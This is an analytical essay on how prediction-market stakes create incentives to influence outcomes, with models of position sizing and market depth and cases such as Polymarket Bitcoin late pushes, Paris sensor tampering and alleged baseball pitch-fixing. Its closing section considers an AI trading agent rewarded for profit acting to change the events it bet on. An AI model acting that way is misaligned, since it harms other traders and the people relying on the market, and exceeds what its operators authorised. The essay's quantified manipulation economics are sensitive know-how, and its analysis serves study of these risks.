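Each trader's effort therefore depends on how far her belief is from the price. Suppose that the price is 20 cents, the optimist believes the chance is 33% and the pessimist believes it is 11%. They are the only two traders in the market, so their positions are equal and opposite. But the optimist's belief is 13 points from the price and the pessimist's is 9, so the optimist increases her effort until its marginal cost is one and a half times the marginal cost at which the pessimist stops. The optimist's belief is closer to 50%, where a given change in the log-odds has the largest effect on the probability, so she expects the same effort to change the probability more.

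Above 50 cents, the pessimist makes more effort to influence the outcome than the optimist does, and the two efforts cancel only at exactly 50 cents. In this example, the net effect is to raise the chance of whichever outcome is priced as less likely, though never by enough to move the price past 50 cents. A manager who set up the market to learn about the project has therefore also changed its chance of success. Even when the efforts cancel, both traders have spent resources on them, which Ottaviani and Sørensen count as waste.

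The direction of the net effect depends on the assumption that helping and harming cost the same. It is probably much cheaper to delay a real factory's opening by a week than to bring it forward by a week. If so, the pessimists could have the larger effect even when the price is below 50 cents. The paper is purely theoretical and leaves it to others to measure how much traders influence outcomes in practice.

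### What risk aversion changes

Risk aversion limits the size of the position. In the model, a risk-neutral trader who disagreed with the price would buy without limit, because she would expect a profit on every contract and her own buying does not raise the price. A risk-averse trader stops when the expected profit on another contract no longer makes up for the added risk. The optimist in the example above would hold 0.69/A contracts. If she would pay about $25 to avoid tossing a coin for $1,000, A is 0.00005 and she holds about 13,900. If she would pay about $100 to avoid it, A is 0.0002 and she holds about 3,500.

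Risk aversion can make acting either more or less attractive to a trader who already holds a position. The table applies the same utility function to the action that costs $5,000 and raises the probability by 40 percentage points.

| What the trader would pay to avoid a $1,000 coin toss | Contracts needed if the chance rises from 50% to 90% | Contracts needed if the chance rises from 2% to 42% |
|---|---|---|
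| Nothing (risk-neutral) | 12,500 | 12,500 |
| About $25 | About 11,400 | About 15,800 |
| About $100 | About 10,700 | No number is enough |

Raising the chance from 50% to 90% removes most of the trader's uncertainty, so the $5,000 works partly as insurance and she will act with a smaller position. Raising it from 2% to 42% increases her uncertainty. Instead of almost certainly losing a small bet, she has spent $5,000 on a gamble that will probably fail. The most cautious trader in the table would refuse to do this even with a million contracts, because under this utility function further winnings soon add almost nothing to her utility.

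Risk aversion therefore offers some protection where contracts are cheapest, as long as the action leaves the result uncertain, but much less against a trader who can guarantee the outcome. If the $5,000 raised the chance from 2% to 100%, even the most cautious trader would need only about 5,100 contracts, which would cost her about $102.

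## Choosing the position and the action together

So far the trader has held a given number of contracts and then considered whether to act. But if she discovers a month before the deadline that she can get the factory open, she can buy more "yes" contracts before doing the work. The forecaster who makes the same discovery can only change his report. Raising it from 60% to 95% increases his stake from $20 to $90.

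### How much to bet

The Kelly rule is a formula for how much of one's money to bet. It maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, which over a long series of bets also gives the fastest growth. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, give the version for $1 contracts. A trader who believes the probability is p, when the price is q, should spend this fraction of her wealth:

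(p − q)/(1 − q).

Suppose she has $10,000 and "yes" costs 50 cents.

| | She believes the chance is 60% | She can raise the chance to 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction of wealth spent | 20% | 90% |
| Outlay | $2,000 | $9,000 |
| Contracts | 4,000 | 18,000 |
| Expected profit before the cost of acting | $400 | $8,100 |

If she kept her original 4,000 contracts, raising the chance from 60% to 95% would add $1,400 to her expected profit. If she buys more contracts first, the same action adds $7,700. She values the effort of working weekends at $2,000, so she would do it only with the larger position.

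At a price of 50 cents, the Kelly fraction is 2p − 1, which is also the forecaster's stake in Brier points when he reports p. Both stakes therefore grow by a factor of 4.5. But the firm multiplies the forecaster's stake by $100, while the trader's stake is a fraction of the 20,000 contracts her whole wealth would buy. If the factory opens, she will have $19,000, enough for 34,200 contracts on the next event she can influence in the same way. The forecaster's next question will still be worth at most $100 to him.

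Many bettors stake only part of the Kelly amount in case they are wrong. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this is the same as a full Kelly bet on a belief somewhere between the bettor's own and the market price. A trader with a hunch that the factory will open might stake a quarter of the Kelly amount and buy 1,000 contracts. If she then discovers that she can bring about the opening herself, and plans to do so, she has much less reason to defer to the market, and her position could grow 18-fold.

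The gap is wider at low prices. With "yes" at 2 cents, the trader would buy about 10,200 contracts under the Kelly formula if she believes the chance is 4%, and about 474,000 if she can raise it to 95%. She would probably not find that many for sale at 2 cents, and the formula assumes that her buying does not move the price.

### What market depth allows

Suppose instead that each contract she buys raises the price of the next one by k dollars. Starting from a price of q, n contracts cost qn + kn²/2. If her action, at a cost of c, brings the probability to q + g, her expected profit is

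gn − kn²/2 − c.

She does best by buying until the price reaches the probability that her action will produce, which takes g/k contracts. Her expected profit is then

g²/(2k) − c.

For example, if an event is priced at 5 cents and she can make it 95% likely, g is 0.9. If k is $0.00001, every 1,000 contracts she buys raise the price by one cent. She buys 90,000 contracts at an average of 50 cents and expects to make $40,500 before the cost of acting. If each contract moves the price ten times as much, she buys 9,000 and expects to make $4,050.

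An action that costs $5,000 is worthwhile in the deeper market if it lifts the probability more than about 32 points above the price. It is never worthwhile in the thinner market, because even a lift of 100 points would only cover the cost. Her money can also limit her position before the market's depth does. With $10,000 she could buy 40,000 contracts in the deeper market, the last of them at 45 cents, and expect $28,000.

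If the true chance was 15% when the price was 5 cents, she could have expected $500 of this profit just from buying, and her action adds the other $40,000.

The formula also connects the market to the Brier score. Someone who receives S dollars per point for improving a forecast from q to q + g expects to gain S × g². A market with price impact k therefore offers the trader the same terms as a Brier score at 1/(2k) dollars per point, which is $50,000 in the deeper market, compared with the $100 the firm paid its forecaster. The two match because facing a proper scoring rule is equivalent to choosing a quantity from a continuous schedule of offers, a result that Hanson (2007) credits to Savage (1971) in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*. So the trader's gain on a single event is also limited, but the limit rises with the quantity that other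 people are willing to sell her.

*Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) gives a rough idea of how large k is in practice. It uses Polymarket trades from 2024 and 2025 to estimate how many dollars of net buying typically accompanied a five-point rise in price. The table converts these estimates into the best plan for a trader who can raise the chance of an event priced at 50 cents to 90%, if the price keeps rising at the same rate per contract.

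| Type of market | Dollars behind a five-point move (median) | Contracts bought | Outlay | Expected profit before the cost of acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | $6,800 | 104,000 | $73,000 | $21,000 |
| Technology | $8,144 | 124,000 | $87,000 | $25,000 |
| All types | $21,773 | 332,000 | $232,000 | $66,000 |
| Sports | $110,183 | 1,680,000 | $1,180,000 | $336,000 |

These conversions extrapolate a long way from the data. Ibrahim and Zaki could detect a price impact for only 43% of the contracts they examined. They also warn that their figures measure the money that accompanied past price changes, not the offers available in the market, so a trader in a hurry might pay much more than the conversions suggest.

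Ibrahim and Zaki found that moving a price and having journalists quote it costs roughly $0.7 million to $1.0 million per quoted move in obscure and prominent markets alike, because thin markets are cheap to move but seldom quoted. Market depth matters much more for a trader who can change the event. She makes more money in a deep market because each purchase raises the price less, so she can buy more at a profit. Growth in a market therefore makes its price harder to move but raises the reward for influencing its outcome. Dubach (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, cites Tsang and Yang's finding that price impact in Polymarket's 2024 presidential market fell roughly tenfold as the market matured. By the formula, that would multiply the trader's maximum profit by ten.

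Dubach's data give some support for treating k as constant. In the typical Polymarket order book, the best price had about 14% of the contracts on offer at the ten nearest price levels, compared with 10% if they were evenly distributed. But ten levels may cover only a small part of the range from 5 to 95 cents, and in 9% of markets more than half of those contracts were at the best price. The gap between the best buying and selling prices was about 18% of the price for contracts under 10 cents, compared with 4% for contracts near 50 cents. An 18% gap is expensive for an ordinary bettor, but on a 2-cent contract it is a fraction of a cent, which hardly matters to someone who can make the event likely.

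### The cap under an automated market maker

Some prediction markets use an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and trades with anyone. The most common kind follows Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule. *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* (2016) gives its cost function for a single yes-or-no contract. Starting from a price of q, it makes n "yes" contracts cost

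b ln(1 − q + q × e^(n/b)).

The operator chooses b, the market's liquidity. A larger b means that each purchase moves the price less. If the trader makes the event certain, she collects n dollars, and subtracting the cost leaves a profit of

−b ln(q + (1 − q) × e^(−n/b)).

As n grows, the second term inside the logarithm shrinks towards zero, and her profit approaches b ln(1/q) without ever exceeding it.

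With b at $10,000 and a starting price of 50 cents, the cap is $6,931. She would make $3,799 with 10,000 contracts and $6,864 with 50,000. Another 50,000 would add only about $67, because she would pay almost a dollar for each. With a starting price of 2 cents, the cap is $39,120.

Chen and Pennock (2012), in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, reach the same limit from the market maker's side. The market maker loses most when the final price gives probability 1 to the outcome that occurs. The operator can therefore limit the reward for influencing the outcome by choosing a small b, much as the firm limits its forecaster's reward by choosing what a point is worth. A smaller b also makes the market less liquid. Chen and Pennock show that for a given maximum loss, no design is more liquid than another at every price, so an operator who wants more liquidity at every price has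 to risk more money.

The cap limits what traders as a group can take from the market maker. One trader can still win more than the cap, with the excess coming from other traders. If she buys until the price rises from 50 cents to 99 and doubters sell until it falls back to 50, she can buy again, and the doubters will bear the extra loss.

### When two traders decide the outcome

In *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014) and *Trading On A Rigged Game* (2016), Chakraborty and Das study two people, Alice and Bob, who can trade on an outcome that their own votes determine. Each receives a private signal of 0 or 1 and later votes 0 or 1. An honest vote matches the signal, and voting costs nothing. The contract pays the average of the two votes in dollars, so it pays $0, $0.50 or $1. If the outcome is a product launch, Alice's signal could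 be whether she believes she can finish her share on time, and her vote could be whether she does.

Alice trades first, with an automated market maker whose opening price is 50 cents. Bob may trade next, and if he doesn't, he votes honestly. Alice knows the probability that Bob will trade.

Her trade reveals how she will vote, because if she has pushed the price above 50 cents, she gains by voting 1 whatever Bob does. Bob's vote then determines the payout. If he also votes 1, the contract pays $1 and he profits by pushing the price up to $1. If he votes 0, it pays 50 cents and he profits by pushing the price back down to 50 cents. He chooses whichever vote is more profitable, regardless of his own signal.

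Under the quadratic rule, his profit is proportional to the square of the distance he moves the price, so he changes sides when Alice leaves the price at 75 cents, halfway between 50 cents and $1. The threshold is 80 cents under the logarithmic rule and 72.75 cents under the spherical rule, another proper scoring rule. If Alice pushes the price down instead, the thresholds are 25, 20 and 27.25 cents respectively.

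When Alice expects Bob to trade, she stops exactly at the threshold, where he has just enough profit left to join her. She could take a larger position, but Bob would then oppose her. In a logarithmic market with b at $10,000, they take the full $6,931 from the market maker, and Alice gets 67.81% of it, or $4,700. Her share would be 75% under the quadratic rule and 78.32% under the spherical one.

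At this point, the price carries little information. Alice sets it at 80 or 20 cents regardless of how strong her belief is, so an observer learns only which signal she thinks Bob is more likely to have. If Bob then trades, the final price matches the outcome exactly. A manager checking the market's record would find it perfect, even though the price revealed almost nothing about whether the product was ready.

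Prices remain informative only if Bob is very likely to stay out. Alice then has to predict an honest vote, so she moves the price to the average vote she expects. As long as her signal has some bearing on Bob's, an observer who knows the set-up can work out her signal from the price. In an example from Chakraborty and Das under the quadratic rule, Alice thinks Bob has a 75% chance of holding a 1, and she prices honestly only if the chance that he will stay out is above about 95%. In two examples under the logarithmic rule, the threshold is 83% when each signal is wrong 40% of the time and 96% when each is wrong 10% of the time.

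Adding people who affect the outcome but do not trade can help. Chakraborty and Das sketch a version with extra honest voters in which Bob's thresholds depend on his own signal, so the side he chooses reveals that signal. Extra traders with no vote make little difference unless they trade between Alice and Bob. The model probably makes collusion look easier than it is because voting costs nothing, whereas missing a product deadline on purpose could cost an employee more than a small internal market would pay.

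### Suspicion, opponents and penalties

A large order can reveal a trader's plan to influence the event. In the classic trading models that Ibrahim and Zaki cite, a large order moves the price because other traders cannot rule out that the buyer has private information. A trader who can influence the event therefore needs sellers to believe she is an ordinary buyer.

Suppose the event has a 5% chance unless someone interferes, and sellers suspect a 20% chance that a large buyer can raise it to 95%. They will want at least 23 cents a contract from her. In the deeper market described above, that cuts her best expected profit from $40,500 to about $25,900. If they put that chance at 50%, they will want 50 cents, and her profit falls to about $10,100. She can split her order into small pieces, but this takes time, and she may have to act before the deadline. The same problem limits how often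 she can do it. In Dai and colleagues' model of Bitcoin contracts, a manipulator sometimes holds back because a push moves the price less when everyone expects it.

Her purchases also give the people on the other side of her 90,000 contracts a reason to want the event not to happen, and some of them may be able to affect it too. Opposing efforts generally do not cancel out in Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, but a single large opponent would have a strong reason to resist. Dubach measured how concentrated the traders supplying Polymarket's standing offers were. The median market had the equivalent of 32 equal-sized traders, and the most concentrated had roughly three. If each sold her the same amount, preventing a 90-point price rise would save each trader about $2,500 in the median market and $27,000 in the most concentrated one. Most professional sellers could not affect a factory, but they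 could complain to the exchange.

An exchange's position limit may keep a trader well below the position they would otherwise choose. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) notes that the Iowa Electronic Markets and PredictIt, an American political betting site, limited each trader to a few thousand dollars.

The threat of punishment affects the size of her position only if a larger position increases the expected punishment. Suppose investigators look harder at bigger winners, so that each contract adds 10 cents to her expected penalty. In the deeper market she then stops buying at 85 cents instead of 95, holds 80,000 contracts and expects to make $32,000. Çetin (2025) similarly found that insiders who know an asset's value but cannot change it do best to stop trading before the price reaches that value if they face legal risk. *Insider and stealth trading with dynamic legal risk* (2026)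 builds on that work and argues that the threat of prosecution rules out arbitrarily large trades.

A fixed fine, by contrast, adds the same amount to the cost of acting however many contracts she holds. If the fine is $5,000, she gives up the plan in the thinner market, where she expected to make $4,050. In the deeper market she still expects to make $35,500 after paying it, so she buys all 90,000 contracts as before.

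## Traders who acted on the events they had bet on

Since February 12, 2026, Polymarket has opened a new five-minute Bitcoin contract every five minutes. Dai and colleagues argue that a small group of traders repeatedly profited from these contracts by buying or selling Bitcoin just before a contract closed. Because Polymarket's blockchain records every trade, their study covers innocent and losing bets as well as suspicious ones. Press reports from July 2026 quote the study's first version. The November 23 version has newer figures and covers a later change in Polymarket's rules.

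### When a late push pays

The study's model has a manipulator who holds a contract and can also trade Bitcoin:

1. She buys an "up" contract for 50 cents.
2. An ordinary order reaches the Bitcoin market. It may come from someone who knows what Bitcoin is really worth or from someone trading for unrelated reasons. A purchase raises the price and a sale lowers it.
3. Just before the close, she can push, which means buying Bitcoin to lift the price.
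4. The contract settles on the resulting price plus some random noise, because the oracle combines many exchanges and she does not control them all.

The trader does nothing if the price has already risen, because she is winning, but if it has fallen, she buys Bitcoin to push it up. The push costs her only the premium she paid above the Bitcoin's expected value, because she owns the Bitcoin afterwards. In Dai and colleagues' illustrative example, the premium is about 27 cents, and the push raises her chance of winning from zero to about 37%. The threshold c/d is then about 0.74 contracts, so her single contract is enough to make the push worthwhile.

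The manipulator does not do this every time, because Bitcoin sellers learn from experience. They cannot tell her order from anyone else's, but the more often manipulators buy late, the less a late purchase suggests good news about Bitcoin, and the less sellers raise their price in response. In the example, she does best when she accounts for about 4% of contract purchases, and she earns about 5 cents on each.

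An ordinary buyer in the same example pays 50 cents for a contract that wins only 47% of the time. Without manipulation, a genuine late purchase would bring the price back to its starting point after an early fall. Sellers who suspect a push raise the price by less, so the contract loses more often. Of every dollar that ordinary buyers lose this way, the manipulator keeps only about 7 cents after costs. About 20 cents pays for her pushes, and the remaining 73 cents goes to the prediction market's market maker, the dealer who sells the contracts. The dealer cannot charge less than 50 cents, even though the contract is worth less on average, because its selling price would then be below its own buying price.

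The model cannot show how the incentive grows with the position, because everyone in it trades one contract or one unit of Bitcoin at a time. In the model, the manipulator's expected profit falls towards zero as the contract gets longer, because more ordinary trading happens before the close and Bitcoin's price is more likely to have moved too far for one push to reverse.

### The last ten seconds

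Dai and colleagues looked for price pushes on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange by volume. Binance's price usually stays close to the oracle's, but whether it ended above or below the starting price matched the contract's official result only about 85% of the time. They measured net order flow, the dollar value of purchases minus sales, in each ten-second interval of the five-minute cycles. They compared the 56 days after the contract's launch with 100 days in 2025, before Polymarket offered any of these short Bitcoin contracts.

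After the launch, net order flow in the last ten seconds, relative to the earlier part of the cycle, was about 50% higher than before. Price movements in those ten seconds were about 15% larger.

Polymarket's small market could disturb the much larger Bitcoin market on Binance. In the median cycle, about 105,000 contracts changed hands on Polymarket, against $3.15 million of Bitcoin on Binance. But a manipulator needs only to push the price past its starting point at the end of the cycle, and in the median cycle the price moved just 6.6 basis points (hundredths of a percent) over the whole five minutes.

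Late trading could have risen after the launch for other reasons, so the differences between cycles are more informative. In about 6% of cycles, the contract still cost between 40 and 60 cents ten seconds before the close, so a small push could decide the outcome. The final burst of trading, again measured relative to the trading before it, was about 3.9 times as large in these cycles as in the others.

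Part of the price movement in the final ten seconds also reversed within the next ten seconds, on average about a quarter of it in the near-even cycles and about a tenth in the others. There was no such reversal before the launch. Real news about Bitcoin should have a lasting effect on its price, whereas the effect of manipulation should wear off once the manipulator stops buying.

Polymarket's fifteen-minute Bitcoin contract used the same settlement rule and was heavily traded, but late order flow rose by only about 7% when it settled. Dai and colleagues found no detectable effect on the size of price movements and no reversal. These results fit the model's prediction about longer contracts.

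### Pushes that changed the result

Dai and colleagues ranked cycles by how large the final burst was compared with a typical ten seconds in the same cycle, and labelled the top tenth, 1,613 cycles, as manipulated. That cut-off is a convention, not an estimate of the share of contracts that traders manipulated. The measure is also more likely to pick out quiet cycles, where an ordinary large order stands out more, which may partly explain why the labelled cycles cluster at night and on weekends.

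The ranking ignores which side won. The table shows how often the less likely side won when a large burst of trading favoured it.

| Price of the favourite ten seconds before the close | Large bursts against the favourite | Underdog's win rate after these bursts | Underdog's win rate in normal cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60 cents | 136 | 65.4% | 41.4% |
| 60–70 cents | 145 | 68.3% | 29.1% |
| 70–80 cents | 94 | 54.3% | 17.7% |
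| 80–90 cents | 125 | 54.4% | 8.7% |
| 90 cents or more | 304 | 34.2% | 1.0% |

The bets in the last row would have been very profitable for anyone who planned the burst. Contracts at 10 cents or less won about a third of the time, so $1,000 spent on them would have returned at least $3,400 on average.

The table is better evidence that pushes work than that they were deliberate, because heavy selling of Bitcoin lowers its price whatever the seller's motive. The label also seems to cover some innocent trading. When the favourite cost 90 cents or more, 300 of the 604 large bursts went in its favour. The favourite wins 99% of such cycles anyway, so a manipulator would have had almost no reason to pay for those bursts.

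### The 821 wallets

Dai and colleagues identify manipulators by their profits, without observing their intent or matching them to trades on Binance. They count a wallet (a blockchain account) as a manipulator if it traded in at least five of the labelled cycles and made a total of at least $2,000 in them. Of 243,155 wallets, 821 met this test. Together they made $8.2 million in the labelled cycles, or about $5,100 per cycle, and roughly broke even in the rest. In the labelled cycles, ordinary traders lost $7.6 million and market makers lost $0.6 million.

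The selection rule guarantees that these wallets made money in the labelled cycles. Breaking even in the other cycles does not rule out luck, because a group that had only been lucky would also have had ordinary results in those cycles. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that a trader could pass their test through luck or unrelated information. The $8.2 million is therefore a rough estimate of what manipulators took. It leaves out anyone who tried and lost, and one person may control several wallets.

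The figure also excludes fees and the cost of the pushes on Binance, though that cost may have been small. In a typical labelled cycle, a burst just large enough to qualify was about $290,000 of Bitcoin. A manipulator who resold it for an average of five basis points less than she paid would have lost about $145 before exchange fees.

### Could it have been hedging?

A market maker who has sold many "up" contracts loses money if Bitcoin rises. Buying Bitcoin offsets that risk, but the purchases may also push the price up. This trading would look similar to manipulation even though no one was trying to change the result.

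Dai and colleagues give two reasons to doubt the hedging explanation. When one side is almost certain to win, small movements in Bitcoin hardly affect the contract's value, so there is little to hedge. Yet bursts against a favourite priced at 90 cents or more still overturned the result about a third of the time. Market makers' exposure also built up steadily during the cycle, while the matching Bitcoin purchases came in the last ten seconds.

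The argument from timing seems weaker. If Bitcoin is near its starting price, a small movement has little effect on the likely outcome with four minutes left but may decide the contract with five seconds left. A market maker might therefore need to do most of its hedging at the end, and selling the Bitcoin afterwards would also produce a reversal. Dai and colleagues accept that hedging makes sense in the near-even cycles, where the bursts were largest. The bursts in nearly decided cycles are harder to explain as hedging.

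### Settling on an average price

On August 7, 2026, about three weeks after Bloomberg reported the study's findings, Polymarket began settling these contracts on an average price instead of the price at a single moment. From August 14, the average covered 60 seconds. A manipulator who moves Bitcoin's price for only the last ten seconds now moves the settlement price a sixth as much as before. To have the same effect as before, she has to move Bitcoin's price six times as much or hold it up for the whole minute while other traders sell to her.

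The bursts and reversals largely disappeared under the 60-second rule. Large bursts against the favourite no longer helped the underdog win, and traders did not seem to adapt by spreading their pushes over the minute. Dai and colleagues applied their profit test to the 79 days before the change and found 921 wallets that made $7.4 million in labelled cycles. The same wallets made $8,000 over 79 days under the new rule.

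A group chosen for its past winnings would usually do worse later, so the drop in profits probably overstates the effect. The disappearance of the bursts does not depend on how the wallets were chosen, but it also fits the hedging explanation, because an average price also reduces the need to hedge at the last second.

The new rule made the result harder to change but did not limit how many contracts a trader could hold. Some exchanges already had similar protection. CME Group, a large US derivatives exchange operator, settles its hourly event contracts on an average over the last 30 or 60 seconds, and Nasdaq's binary options on its 100-stock index settle in a closing auction that pools many traders' orders.

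### The Paris temperature readings

Polymarket settled its contracts on the temperature in Paris by the day's highest reading at one weather station, at Charles de Gaulle airport. On April 6, 2026, the reading there rose about 4°C in 12 minutes, reached 22.5°C and then fell back, according to ΤΑ ΝΕΑ's *Polymarket* (2026), which cites the French broadcaster BFMTV. An account only a few days old collected more than $14,000. On April 15, the reading jumped again from 18°C to 22°C for a few minutes. No neighbouring station recorded either change.

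NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that on April 15 one trader spent $119, about 20 times their usual bet, and made a profit of $21,398. That works out to about 21,500 contracts at just over half a cent each. ΤΑ ΝΕΑ describes what appears to be the same bet as a purchase of "no" contracts shortly before the jump, so the trader was betting against an outcome that the market priced as almost certain.

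Météo-France, the national weather service, filed a complaint with the airport police about tampering with its equipment, and the police began an investigation. Two meteorologists told BFMTV that the readings were hard to explain by natural causes, and online forum users speculated about a portable heat source. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Kim (2026), in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, reported on April 23 that nobody had confirmed the cause. Even proof of tampering would not show that whoever tampered with the sensor had also placed the bet.

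If someone did heat the sensor, this was settlement manipulation, because the weather in Paris stayed the same. The contract was especially vulnerable to this because it paid on the daily maximum temperature. A few minutes of heat can set that maximum, though they would barely change a daily average.

The equipment would have cost very little, so the main downside was the risk of punishment. ΤΑ ΝΕΑ reports a maximum penalty of seven years in prison and a €300,000 fine. Even if the plan had been certain to work and carried no risk of prison, a 6% or 7% chance of paying the full fine would have cancelled the expected gain from the April 15 bet.

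Polymarket did not reverse the payouts. On April 19 it switched without announcement to a sensor at Le Bourget, another Paris airport. Critics objected that the contract still depended on a single data source. In July, France's gambling regulator ordered internet providers to block the whole platform (Mamudi, 2026, *France blocks Polymarket citing weak integrity*).

### The baseball pitches

US prosecutors accuse two Cleveland Guardians pitchers, Emmanuel Clase and Luis Ortiz, of agreeing with gamblers to throw certain pitches outside the strike zone so that they would count as balls. Both men have pleaded not guilty. According to the November 2025 indictment, gamblers won at least $400,000 on Clase's pitches between 2023 and 2025 (*Two Cleveland Guardians pitchers charged with betting on pitches*, Los Angeles Times, 2025). The gamblers used betting platforms rather than event contracts,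 but a stake creates the same kind of incentive in both.

According to Complex's *Judge Keeps Wire Fraud Charge Alive Against Guardians Pitchers*, gamblers allegedly bet about $13,000 on June 15, 2025, that Ortiz's first pitch of an inning would be a ball, and received about $26,000. Ortiz was allegedly to get about $5,000 for throwing the pitch, and Clase another $5,000 for arranging it.

The payout implies that the platforms put the chance of a ball at about 50%. If the agreement made a ball almost certain, the $10,000 in bribes raised that chance by about 50 percentage points, so the gamblers needed a payout of at least $20,000 to break even on average. Their payout was $26,000, which left a profit of $3,000 after the bribes. With a limit of $5,000 per bet, the same pitch would have won them only $5,000 for $10,000 in bribes.

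Prosecutors allege that Ortiz agreed to throw another pitch outside the strike zone on June 27 for about $7,000, and that gamblers bet about $18,000 on it and received about $37,000. Both Ortiz pitches landed outside the zone, but prosecutors say another attempt failed. In May 2025, Clase allegedly threw a pitch that he meant to be a ball, but the batter swung and missed, which made it a strike.

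One bad pitch usually does a pitcher little harm on the field, so the main risk is being caught. Ortiz earned $782,600 in 2025, so even a 1% chance of losing a year's pay would have cost him more on average than the $5,000. Clase had a five-year, $20 million contract. Prosecutors told the jury that both were short of money and that Clase's bank account had fallen to $4,500, according to KSL's *Fate of Cleveland Guardians pitchers Emmanuel Clase and Luis Ortiz*.

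The trial concerned 18 pitches by Clase and two by Ortiz. Prosecutors relied on video of the pitches, testimony from men they described as participants, and text messages about "chickens" and "roosters", which they said were code. The defence said the messages were about birds, because Clase was interested in cockfighting, and criticized prosecutors for not calling a key witness. On December 3, 2026, the jury told the judge it was at an impasse, according to TSN's *Jury in betting trial of Guardians’ Clase, Ortiz* (2026). Deliberations were due to resume the following week.

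### Santos's attendance and the Dortmund bombing

People who trade on their own behaviour can influence the outcome without paying someone else to act, as the gamblers in the baseball case allegedly did. In July 2026 the CFTC issued an order concerning George Santos, a former US congressman, and a contract on his own attendance at an event. Someone who holds a contract on their own attendance can decide the outcome by going or staying at home. If changing plans costs them the equivalent of $50 and shifts the probability by 50 percentage points in their favour, a position of 100 contracts is enough to cover that cost.

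In April 2017 a man bombed the team bus of Borussia Dortmund, a German football club whose shares trade on the stock market. He had bought, partly with borrowed money, put options on the shares, which gain value when the share price falls. The explosions injured a player and a police officer. In November 2018 a court in Dortmund found that he had wanted to profit from a fall in the shares, convicted him of attempted murder and sentenced him to 14 years in prison. He admitted the bombing but denied that he had meant to kill anyone.

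Published figures for what he spent and what he could have won vary widely. His possible gain depended on how far the shares fell, and they fell only slightly. Put options can pay more when the harm is greater, whereas an event contract pays the same $1 however the event comes about.

### Knowing and causing

The trades on Nicolás Maduro's removal from power in Venezuela paid out about half a million dollars, far more than the bets in Paris or on either of Ortiz's pitches, but whoever made them may only have known about the removal in advance. NPR mentions bets on his removal as a case of suspected insider trading. The payout is also very small compared with what it would cost a private individual to remove a president.

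To show that a trader caused an event, an investigator needs some idea of what would have happened without the trader. In Paris, readings from neighbouring weather stations provide a comparison. For Bitcoin, Dai and colleagues could look at trading before the contract existed and at prices just after each close. No one can observe how a baseball pitcher would otherwise have thrown a given pitch, so prosecutors had to rely heavily on messages and testimony.

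A trader can also have inside information about an event and influence its outcome. Prosecutors say the baseball gamblers bet on inside information that a pitcher had agreed to throw a ball instead of a strike. An official who helps plan an operation might know its date and be able to move it by a few days, which could decide the outcome of a contract with a deadline.

### Did larger stakes go with costlier acts?

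| Case | Outlay | Payout | Act | Main cost of acting | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, April 15, 2026 | $119 | About $21,500 | Suspected tampering with a sensor | Risk of punishment | Police investigation |
| Ortiz, June 15, 2025 | About $13,000 | About $26,000 | Alleged deliberate ball | About $10,000 in bribes | Jury at an impasse |
| Ortiz, June 27, 2025 | About $18,000 | About $37,000 | Alleged deliberate ball | At least $7,000 in bribes | Jury at an impasse |
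| Maduro, January 2026 | $38,533 | About $524,000 | None known | None known | Suspected insider trading |
| Dortmund, April 2017 | Figures vary | Depended on the share price | Bombing | 14 years in prison | Convicted in 2018 |

In these cases, traders with larger stakes did not consistently go to greater trouble or expense to influence the event. The amount spent on a bet is also a poor guide to the size of the stake, since the Paris trader's $119 bought almost as large a stake as the $13,000 on Ortiz's first pitch. Apart from the Dortmund bombing, the actual or alleged acts were physically easy: warming a sensor, throwing a bad pitch, or buying Bitcoin and selling it again. Events seem to have attracted manipulation more because they were easy to influence than because the stakes were large.

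Position size still mattered when someone had a cheap way to influence the event. The alleged bribes for Ortiz's first pitch were worth paying only with a stake above about $20,000. At the same price, the Paris trader's usual bet would have paid about $1,100, which might cover the cost of a hairdryer but would hardly justify risking prison. If the trader knew that the reading would jump, the theory predicts a bet much larger than usual, and this one was 20 times the usual amount. An insider who had not caused the jump would also bet more, so the large bet alone cannot show who caused it.

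The few known cases are also a biased sample. People notice a bombing even if no one suspects a financial motive, but a deliberate bad pitch looks like an ordinary mistake, so easy acts are probably even more common than the table suggests. On the other hand, investigators and journalists look harder at large winnings, so the table may be missing cases with small positions.

The evidence leaves out people who held large positions and could have changed the result but chose not to. Without them, nobody can work out how much an extra $10,000 of stake raises the chance that a trader will act. The Bitcoin study comes closest to including them because it covers all 243,155 wallets, not just the 821 it flags. But the blockchain does not show which of the other owners had enough Bitcoin to move the price and did not move it.

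## When a profit reward leads an AI agent to act on the event

An AI trading agent with 100,000 "yes" contracts on the factory opening has the same stake in the outcome as a human trader would, but it may never act to influence that outcome. Whether it acts depends on how its developers trained it, what they told it to do and which tools they gave it.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes having a reason to act from acting on it. An incentive is "present" if a behaviour would improve the system's performance, "revealed" if the system would learn that behaviour more often than by chance, given enough capacity and training, and "pursued" if the system behaves that way. So an incentive is a property of the reward and the setting, while a disposition, or tendency to behave in some way, is a property of the agent.

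A profit reward gives an AI agent a reason to influence an event only if the reward depends on an outcome that is still undecided and the agent can affect the event. The agent will then act on that reason only if training reinforces such actions or if it works them out for itself after someone tells it to make money. The same goes for a score-rewarded forecaster, an AI system rewarded for the accuracy of its stated probabilities.

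### The path from action to reward

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, analyse such situations with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show what affects what. Suppose an agent could choose its effect on the event separately from everything else that its decision affects. If that choice would matter to its expected reward, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on the event. In symbols, this means that for every optimal policy and some decision d,

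E[U with the event as it would be under d] ≠ E[U],

where U is the agent's reward. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive if and only if a path of arrows runs from the agent's decision through the event to its reward.

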